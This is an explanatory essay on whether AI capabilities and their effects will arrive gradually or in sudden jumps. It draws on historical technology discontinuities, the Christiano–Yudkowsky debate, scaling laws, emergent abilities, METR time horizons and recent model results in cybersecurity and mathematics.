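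Sixteen of the 38 trends tracked a product feature that is desirable but isn't the product's main purpose, such as the size of ships. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Six trends more closely measured how well a product did its job, such as the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day. These six had two jumps in total, both smaller than a century of progress. Christiano would predict this pattern, but six is a very small sample. Even if 30% of all such trends contained a jump of a century or more, a random sample of six would include none of them 12% of the time.

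### How the choice of cases affects the count

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one clear jump of a century or more. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper bound because its researchers went looking for jumps. The 24% figure that Shah accepted comes from *A prior for technological discontinuities*, which covers 50 technologies chosen less selectively, from a Wikipedia list whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps. But the author mostly judged each technology by reading its Wikipedia article, without measuring anything.

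A researcher from AI Impacts commented that it had studied seven of the technologies on this list with a plausible big jump, and had confirmed three. If the same share of all 12 plausible big jumps is real, about 5 of the 50 technologies, or 10%, have had a clear jump of a century or more. The author guessed 4. He also thinks AI Impacts' test rejects real jumps that left poor records, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press. AI Impacts had hesitated over that case because book prices seem to have fallen about as sharply not long before, when paper replaced parchment.

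The choice of metric can hide a change as well as exaggerate one. Land speed records had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year, and around the time of the first jet-propelled cars they began to rise by 164 miles per hour a year. Measured against a straight line through all the records, this change never amounts to a ten-year jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. Grace warns that this is only a quick observation, but if it holds up, a jump is often a sign of faster progress to come.

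### The boat and the gun

Steady improvement can also bring a sudden reward when it crosses what AI Impacts calls a *payoff threshold*. Its example is a boat that gradually improves until it can reach the next island. Suppose the island is 50 kilometres away and boats gain 2 kilometres of range every year. Going from 46 to 48 kilometres lets people fish a little further out, but going from 48 to 50 lets them reach a second island.

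The Atlantic flight of 1919 crossed a threshold, and so did the missile of 1957. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. By Grace's estimate, a missile that can cross the Atlantic must do so at about 7,000 knots, which was hundreds of years ahead of the trend for aircraft. So even if the range of rockets grew smoothly, the speed of Atlantic delivery would jump once they could reach across the ocean. Grace adds that anyone who followed both trends could plausibly have predicted this jump.

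AI Impacts replies that makers who foresee a large jump in value will spend heavily to reach it early. Its example is a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful when it fires faster than 500 metres a second. Suppose an ordinary gun fires at 100 metres a second, costs $100 and is worth $110 to its buyer, so that each dollar buys $1.10 of value. The fast gun is worth $11,000. It costs $40,000 to make at first, and the cost halves every year.

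| Year | Cost of a fast gun | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | $0.28 |
| 1 | $20,000 | $0.55 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $1.10 |
| 3 | $5,000 | $2.20 |
| 5 | $1,250 | $8.80 |
| 7 | $313 | $35 |

Nobody sells fast guns in year 1, because they would lose money. In year 2 somebody does, and bullet speed jumps fivefold, but a dollar spent on guns still buys $1.10 of value. As Grace (2015) explains in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, a project that is a great deal this year was already a good deal last year, so somebody would have done it then.

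From year 2 on, value for money doubles every year. Incentives determine the level at which this growth starts, but its speed depends on how fast costs fall. If the cost halved every week instead, growth would still start at $1.10 of value per dollar, but buyers would get $35 per dollar five weeks later.

The reply works only if people see the threshold coming, someone has the money to reach it, and money can buy the progress. If nobody thinks of a fast gun until year 7, value for money jumps 32-fold on the day the gun appears. The temperature record for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, jumped in a similar way. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 a ceramic superconducted at about that temperature, and a year later a related one did so above 90 kelvin.

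A jump can also build up when people know about the threshold but won't pay to cross it. After the 1858 telegraph cable failed, eight years passed before another one worked, mostly for lack of support. Cyrus Field, who led the effort, had to keep raising money and founding companies. When the new cable worked, messages sped up all at once, although people had known since 1858 that a cable could carry them.

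Sometimes money can't buy the missing piece. If the fast gun needs an alloy that people can only discover by accident, a rich maker is as stuck as a poor one. Once someone discovers the alloy, the gun may be cheap from the start.

Yudkowsky doubts that investors have enough foresight. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a transcript from September 2021, he points to sharp market moves around Evergrande, a Chinese property company, weeks after he had read about its troubles. He asks why investment should make the effects of AI earlier and smoother if traders react so late. Christiano notes that the overall market had fallen by only 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening. The comparison is also imperfect, because a gun maker only has to be right about guns, while a trader has to guess what other traders will do.

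Even when all the conditions hold, the reply is about value for the buyer, and the effect on other people can still be sudden. If people already live on the next island, they will see their first foreign boat on a particular day, however much it cost to build. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* similarly asks whether progress in large ships was continuous from the perspective of the Aztecs.

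### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, from gunpowder to the best chemical explosives of the 1940s, explosives went from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, was about 4,500 times as powerful as its own weight of TNT. That jump was about eleven doublings, after only two in the previous thousand years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts it at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or over 3,000 with other assumptions about the earlier trend.

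The cost of that power did not clearly improve. These are rough figures in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,400 |
| Early nuclear bombs, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, including development | $111,000 |

AI Impacts calls this evidence weak, partly because the prices for older explosives cover only the material, while the nuclear prices cover much more of the weapon.

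Energy per dollar is also an imperfect measure of a bomb's value to an air force. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated in 1946 that matching the damage at Nagasaki would have taken 125 bombers carrying 1,200 tons of ordinary bombs. Fat Man's explosion was equivalent to about 20,000 tons of TNT, but one huge explosion wastes much of its energy on things it would have destroyed anyway. At the price in the table, 1,200 tons of TNT would have cost about $12 million, compared with about $335 million for another nuclear bomb. But a single plane could carry the nuclear bomb. Grace suspects that the cost of delivery changed more abruptly than the cost of explosives, since planes and crews were much more expensive than ordinary bombs.

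Grace thinks the gun example doesn't explain the jump from nuclear weapons, even though both cases combine a jump in the technical measure with little change in value for money. The gun makers wait until the price is right, but most physicists didn't believe in nuclear weapons until about 1939, so nobody weighed up the cost and decided to wait.

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggests another reason why the costs were so close. The United States was at war and paid for speed, for example by enriching uranium in several ways at once. It may have kept spending more to get the bomb sooner until the bomb was no better value for money than older weapons. She describes this as a guess. If she is right, incentives kept value for money level by making the jump come sooner and cost more.

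A weak nuclear bomb was not an easy first step. Nuclear reactions release around 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass to start. Even the American Davy Crockett, which a reader cited as an example of a weak nuclear bomb, weighed about 35 kilograms and had the force of 10 tons of TNT, making it more than 200 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant adds that physics alone doesn't explain the suddenness, because the bomb also couldn't be built until uranium and plutonium were produced on a large scale. Another rejects this as forcing a pattern onto history.

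Christiano considers a jump as large as the one from nuclear weapons the most extreme he finds plausible for AI. He thinks that a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars would have made nuclear weapons significantly better value than older weapons, but not absurdly so. Under an American plan from 2013, they would cost very roughly $400 per ton of TNT equivalent, about 1/26 the price of TNT. Yudkowsky replies that someone can surely draw a graph on which even the atomic bomb fits the earlier trend.

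### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Yudkowsky says that AlphaGo added very little to earlier AI technology and yet "broke trends on Go performance" (Yudkowsky and Christiano).

Christiano tried to measure the break with Elo ratings, which estimate a player's strength from results. Someone rated 200 points higher should win about three games in four. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind's ratings put its strongest version of 2017 about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That gives

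3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule

At least two of those years came from more powerful hardware, and ratings based on games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate improvement. Taking both into account, Christiano settled on about ten years, twice his estimate earlier in the conversation. That would only just count as a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. Chess programs, which had received far more attention, had no jump of that size between 1984 and 2018.

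Christiano attributes the jump in computer Go to low investment. Very few people had put money into it, so a single programmer could hold the lead until a large laboratory took an interest. He doesn't expect a similar jump with AGI, because by then companies will have put trillions of dollars into AI research and the easy gains will be gone. He would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

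Anyone who followed Go in those years still saw steady progress and then a leap, but his explanation suggests that leaps are more likely where little money has been spent before. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* worked out what a secret Manhattan Project for AI could achieve at a cost of about $1 trillion, 10,000 times as much as the AI projects of the time. Computing power for AI was growing so fast that ordinary progress would have covered the same increase in just under four years. The lead that a secret project can buy shrinks as companies spend more openly.

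Yudkowsky answers that the money may not be in the right place. Someone could put a billion dollars into an unusual area of AI research where nobody else has spent a hundred million, even while trillions go into the rest of the field. Christiano finds it unlikely that a technique could help greatly with general problem-solving but be no use for anything people already do with AI. If it were useful for any of those things, it would attract money earlier.

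### A base rate for AGI

The chance of finding a jump depends on whether we look at a random year or a random level of ability. Suppose a metric rises from 0 to 100 by gaining 1 unit a year for 86 years and 14 units in a single day. A random year has about a 1% chance of containing the jump, but a random level has a 14% chance of falling within it. In AI Impacts' trends, clear jumps worth a century or more of progress averaged about one per thousand years, yet made up 14% of all progress. AGI is a level of ability, so the share of progress is the better guide to whether it will arrive in a jump.

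That 14% comes from trends with an unusual number of jumps. In trends that had at least one clear jump of a century or more, such jumps made up 38% of progress. If only 10% of technologies have one, as the less selective count suggests, the chance that a given level of a given technology will be reached by such a jump is about 0.38 × 0.10, or 4%. Shah also estimated less than 5%, based on facts specific to AI.

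The 4% figure is too low for many purposes because it covers only jumps worth at least a century of progress. AI research is only about seventy years old, and a jump equal to three years of recent progress could matter a great deal. Including clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years would raise AI Impacts' count from 10 events to 15, and nobody has counted the smaller jumps.

The samples also contain nothing that can do research on itself, and no trend as broad as the ability to do most intellectual work. *A prior for technological discontinuities* raises its estimate from 10% for an ordinary technology to 30% for AI, but acknowledges that the adjustment isn't principled. Yudkowsky says he expects AGI to be different, and that if it were just like coal or nuclear weapons, he would worry about it no more than about them. He therefore has little reason to accept the base rate, but he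 also can't expect much support from the history of technology. His case has to rest on evidence about minds and AI, such as the human lead over apes or the effect of AI overtaking human workers.

The base rate still helps to show how strong that evidence must be. If someone starts with a 4% chance that AGI will arrive in a jump, evidence that is ten times as likely with a jump as without one raises that chance to 29%. To raise it to 50%, the evidence would have to be 24 times as likely.

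## Do AI systems gain abilities suddenly as they are scaled up?

Judging by the history of other technologies, AGI has only a small chance of arriving in a jump, so anyone who expects one needs evidence from AI itself. Language models are a good source of evidence because developers have trained them at many sizes and recorded what each could do.

### Loss falls smoothly with scale

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its *loss* on a token depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

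loss = −ln(probability of the correct token)

The model's loss is 0.69 if it gave the correct token a probability of 50%, and 3.0 if it gave only 5%. Developers average the loss over many tokens from text kept out of training. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of this average, so log-perplexity is another name for loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

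In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. No model can remove the 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. If parameters and tokens both grow tenfold, training takes about a hundred times as much computing power:

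| Parameters | Tokens | Relative computing power | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 2.58 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 1.91 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.80 |

Each hundredfold increase in computing power halves the avoidable part of the loss. A later reanalysis changed the constants but not the smooth shape of the curve.

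In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation for why the loss falls smoothly as models are scaled up. A model may learn a great many separate skills, each suddenly, starting with those needed most often. A skill that helps with only one token in a million hardly changes the average loss. The loss would then fall smoothly, just as a total does when it adds up many small drops at scattered thresholds, and any number of sudden gains could occur without being visible in it.

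### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities, which they called *emergent*, were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across several sciences, quotes their criterion that models given a few examples of a task perform at random below a certain scale and well above random beyond it. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, and scores began to climb sharply at 13 billion parameters.

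Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, all-or-nothing scores can jump while the probabilities behind them improve smoothly. Schaeffer's group found that over 92% of the apparent cases of emergence in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, involved just two scores. One gives credit only if the answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct option highest. When the group gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, its improvement looked gradual.

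Suppose every answer has ten digits, and the loss per digit halves with each tenfold increase in computing power:

| Relative computing power | Loss per digit | Digits right out of ten | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 6.7 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025 | 9.8 | 78% |

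On a test with 100 questions, the first two models would almost certainly score zero. A laboratory that had trained only the second and fifth models would see a rise from 0 to 37% and might well report a new ability, although digit accuracy had been improving all along. But even the whole-answer score doesn't really jump, since going from 14% to 78% takes a thousandfold increase in computing power. The rise looks sudden because strict scoring hides the early progress and the models being compared are far apart in computing power.

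This accounts for many of the reported jumps, but probably not all. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites later tests in which sharp jumps remained under continuous scores. On some difficult tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a particular value, and then improved steadily. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions another possibility, that larger models get predictably better at using the examples in a prompt. If so, this one gradual improvement could explain many abilities that seemed to appear separately.

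### Who needs the whole answer?

Someone who uses AI to add up invoices needs the whole total to be right. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is wrong, and it may be worse than no answer because it looks right. For this user, only the last column of the table matters, and it would be odd to call the ability's late arrival a mirage. A researcher trying to predict what the next model can do should instead watch the loss per digit, which starts falling long before any whole answers are correct.

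If a user can easily check answers, the AI can keep trying. A program can check a mathematical proof, for example, but not a diagnosis. If 1.8% of attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts will include a correct answer 84% of the time. With a checker, a model that used 100 units of computing power is about as useful as a model that used a million and gets one try. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Still, the point at which an ability becomes useful depends on both the model and how people use it.

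### Sudden learning inside a single training run

Wei and Schaeffer compared finished models. Some of the clearest jumps turn up in records of a single model during training.

Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described one kind of sudden gain in 2022. They trained a small network on arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock, but with 97 numbers instead of 12. In their best-known example, they trained it on half of all possible division problems and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 training steps, it correctly answered nearly all the problems it had seen. It took close to a million steps to do as well on the problems it had not seen, and most of that improvement came late and quickly. They called this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

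Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a similar network in 2023. It learned addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap around to 0 after 112, from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised the answers. Between about steps 1,400 and 9,400, it built up a general method that treats numbers as angles on a circle, but its answers to new problems stayed poor. Training also penalised large parameters, which worked against memorising, and between about steps 9,400 and 14,000 the memorised answers disappeared and the test results improved abruptly. This improvement came at the end of a long change that didn't show in the test scores, rather like the drift of RNA molecules before they reach a new shape. However, these tiny networks trained repeatedly on the same small table, and large language models learn under very different conditions.

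A second kind of jump occurs in ordinary language models. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and the word "Ada" comes up again, the next word is probably "Lovelace". Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that models make such guesses with a copying circuit, which they called an *induction head*. It needs two attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use. One head records which token came before each token. Another, in a later layer, finds where the current token last appeared and copies the token that followed it.

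A model with one layer can't chain two heads like this. The *Review* reports that of the 34 models in the study, all those with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Olsson's group measured how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, which indicates how well it uses the preceding text. The difference was below 0.15 before the change and about 0.4 after it. With a difference of 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. The overall loss shows only a small bump during the change.

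### Ten runs that differ only by chance

Training starts from random parameter values, and a *seed* determines which ones. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared different seeds to find out how much the timing of new abilities depends on chance. They studied Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Models of the same size learned it at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

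The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Training lasts 143,000 steps, and for most of it the saved copies are 1,000 steps apart. Probability is a continuous score, so Schaeffer's explanation doesn't account for this jump.

To find out what had been missing before the jump, Baherwani and colleagues also took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy of the model just after the jump and put them into the copy just before it. That alone recovered most of the difference between the two. The rest of the model could already do most of the task and only needed to attend to the right tokens, so its unused skill was a small overhang. In an artificial task where the researchers knew the right pattern in advance, they pushed the model towards it, and the model then learned smoothly and almost immediately. These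 results are limited evidence about today's systems, because the largest Pythia model in the study has less than a four-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters and the tasks came down to predicting one token.

Chance also affects comparisons between sizes. Rosie Zhao and colleagues found that on many tasks, some models of a given size succeed and others fail, and the share that succeed grows with size. Suppose the shares are 20%, 50% and 80% at three sizes. Averaged over many seeds, the ability rises in a straight line. But a company usually trains only one large model per size. With one run at each size, there is a 64% chance of a clean jump from failure at smaller sizes to success at larger ones, and a 20% chance that a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded.

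### Can anyone predict a jump from the loss?

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, measured on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could use step-by-step reasoning well. Models with losses below 0.8 developed what OpenAI calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) adds that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems.

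These differences in loss look small. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%. Within that ten-point range, models went from holding conversations to doing research mathematics.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI can forecast the loss fairly well, but it matches abilities to losses mostly in hindsight. Abilities are easier to predict when smaller models already show them to some degree, as when OpenAI forecast parts of GPT-4's performance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, questions how much of the leap in mathematics came from the lower loss, since nearly everything about these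 models improves over time.

Loss can also start to fall faster when plotted against calendar time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate would lower loss by 0.117, as much as 5.3 years at the old rate. By AI Impacts' formula, that is a discontinuity of about 4.6 years, less than half of what AI Impacts counts as substantial.

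None of this contradicts the smooth formula, which relates loss to parameters and data and does not include time. If a company buys far more computing power or finds better methods, its models' loss falls faster. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the steeper fall mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and partly to automation.

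The size of the change is uncertain. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not account for this. If the new method produces 10% fewer tokens from the same text, an equally good model will have an 11% higher loss per token, so GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become 1.01. Progress before 2026 would then have been faster than it appears, and the speed-up smaller.

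### Did reasoning models break the trend?

The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of the company's progress then came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. Reasoning models rely on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reasoning for longer also makes them more capable without lowering their loss.

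Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the shift to reasoning models shows up as a break in the trend. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break there.

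Developers increased reinforcement learning, reasoning length and computing power per answer within the same few months, so Epoch couldn't tell which mattered most. The three measures on which it found faster progress also focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. We don't know whether progress in other abilities sped up as much.

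*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought there were reasonable arguments for a bigger jump, in which scaled-up reinforcement learning would let models succeed at eight-hour software tasks half the time by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached that success rate on tasks of about two and a quarter hours.

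A faster trend of this kind might not last, because a company can shift its spending only once. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of training costs, a company can increase spending on it 99-fold by doubling the training budget. The next 99-fold increase would take a budget 50 times as large.

It can also be hard to tell a single step from a change of slope. Rodriguez recounts METR's finding that Anthropic's internal test scores had been rising about twice as fast from October 2025. Mowshowitz grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would also fit a single step up at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace. Three stronger models that Anthropic had not released made a steeper slope the more likely explanation, but people outside the company who saw only its products had no way to know this.

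### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes their average successful time as the length of each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

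chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If k is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. The horizon measures difficulty in human hours, not how long an AI can work on its own. AI usually finishes these tasks several times faster than people do.

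In March 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at about an hour. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). From 2019 to 2025 they had doubled about every seven months. The March 2025 and November 2026 figures alone imply a doubling every 4.2 months, but they aren't strictly comparable because METR changed its tasks in between.

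The shorter doubling time is a bend in the curve rather than a discontinuity. At the old pace, a time horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026 and reached 27 hours about 13 months later. AI is therefore about a year ahead of the old trend. That lead is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold and built up over many models. It already means tasks nearly four times as long, and it grows by almost a month every month for as long as the new pace lasts.

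Individual models can seem to jump in ability when the measurement is poor. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 in two and a half months, when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval for the new figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain could have been almost nothing or more than tenfold. In January she had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, and by March she thought this was much too low. The November figure was close to her original forecast, though METR was using harder tasks by then.

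Estimates of a model's horizon depend heavily on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January and re-estimated older models. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 therefore grew from 26-fold to 61-fold, and the implied doubling time fell from 6.2 months to 4.9. People had also completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under test conditions, and METR estimated how long the rest would take them.

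Errors in those human times seem to affect the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend under many assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A bias that gets worse on longer tasks could still distort the trend, for instance if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

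### Work that METR's tasks do not resemble

METR designs most of its tasks so that a computer can score them. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists other ways the tasks are easier than real work. The AI doesn't have to deal with other agents, it seldom has to work with limited resources, and its mistakes seldom have serious consequences. The people whose completion times METR uses are also new to each project, and someone who knows the code may be much faster.

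METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement, and AI did worse on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with real work inside AI companies. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's earlier results are 33 and 41 times those estimates. He argues that the gap is growing.

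The gap in level is hard to dispute, but OpenAI's figures leave more room for rapid growth than Naam suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March 2026, and 35% of tasks twice as long by October. So the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. This comparison is rough, because researchers may have handed over different kinds of tasks as the agents improved. But it suggests that performance on real work can lag far behind performance on a benchmark and still follow a similar curve.

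### One upgrade on two scales

Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished, and the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). On Epoch AI's broad index, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, up from 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol (Jaeho Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). At the ordinary rate of 14 points a year, that gain would take between three and four months.

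A single ability can therefore go from nothing to near-perfect within one generation of models, and the experts who build the tests don't always predict it. Breaking into a network takes many steps that all have to work, so a moderate gain in reliability may be enough to explain the result. The institute's wrong forecast is still a problem, because people who run real networks care about whether an attack succeeds. A smoother score would have improved the forecast only if people had been tracking it beforehand.

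Broad indices of AI ability have so far changed pace more than they have jumped. The best candidate for a jump is the one-off gain that came with reasoning models. OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times as fast in 2026, but its own version of Epoch's index had risen by only 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 17% faster than Epoch's 14 points a year. An index averages over many abilities, so a single ability could be about to appear even if the index is rising steadily.

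Loss is the smoothest of these measures and the easiest to forecast from computing power and data, but it is the furthest from anything people want to do with AI. Yudkowsky's argument depends on many abilities arriving together, and loss can't show whether they will. OpenAI's account of 2026 partly supports him, because it places the leaps in mathematics and cybersecurity in the same narrow range below 0.8. But in both fields a computer can often check whether an attempt has worked, and the abilities that METR found lacking in November, such as designing a useful test, did not arrive with those leaps.

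## Does steady progress in AI mean steady effects on the world?

An AI may change very little in the month it goes from slightly worse than people at some task to slightly better, but employers then have a reason to use it. AI Impacts calls this point the *human-competition threshold*. When people do nearly all the intellectual work, overtaking them could suddenly make AI far more valuable, even if its ability rises smoothly. This would also explain why AGI might bring a jump when most technologies don't, since few technologies overtake anything as important and widespread as human beings.

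### Drawing level with people

AI Impacts doubts that there is a single human level for AI to cross. People differ in skill, and everyone is better at some tasks than at others, so AI overtakes one person at one task at a time. A whole job has a threshold mainly when an employer must choose between the person and the machine. For example, a human driver can't use the fast reactions of a computer that can't drive safely. AI Impacts would reconsider if people turned out to differ very little in some ability that matters everywhere.

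When price limits a product's use, crossing a sharp threshold doesn't necessarily make its value jump, as with the fast gun. Suppose a lawyer checks a contract for $30, and an AI does it equally well for $40 this year, $30 next year and $20 the year after. The AI could take over all the work soon after its price matches the lawyer's, but clients would save nothing at first and only $10 per contract a year later.

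The result is different if poor quality holds the AI back. Suppose it costs $1 a contract but misses too many errors for any client to accept. When it becomes reliable enough, the saving goes from nothing to $29 a contract at once. So AI is most likely to cause a jump where it is already cheap and the work has to meet a strict standard. Lawyers could make this jump smaller by letting the weaker AI do a first check, if correcting its work took less time than doing the whole job.

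### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

Mathematics has one of the strictest standards, since a proof with one gap is not a proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, most of them by AI or by people working with it. That is more than were solved in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any one year was four.

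If mathematicians resolved fewer than 32 of these problems in 34 years, the last six months brought more than 34 years of progress. By AI Impacts' formula, that is a discontinuity of over 33 years, about three times the jump that Christiano found for AlphaGo. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates that notable conjectures have had a half-life of about 100 years, though it warns that its sample is probably biased. At that rate, about two of 100 open problems would be resolved every three years. Resolving 32 in six months corresponds to a half-life of 11 months.

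AI's mathematical ability had been improving for years before this. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that five years ago an OpenAI model scored 55% on a test of basic problems, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. In 2023 the company's best model scored 700 out of 800 on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance test. In 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students.

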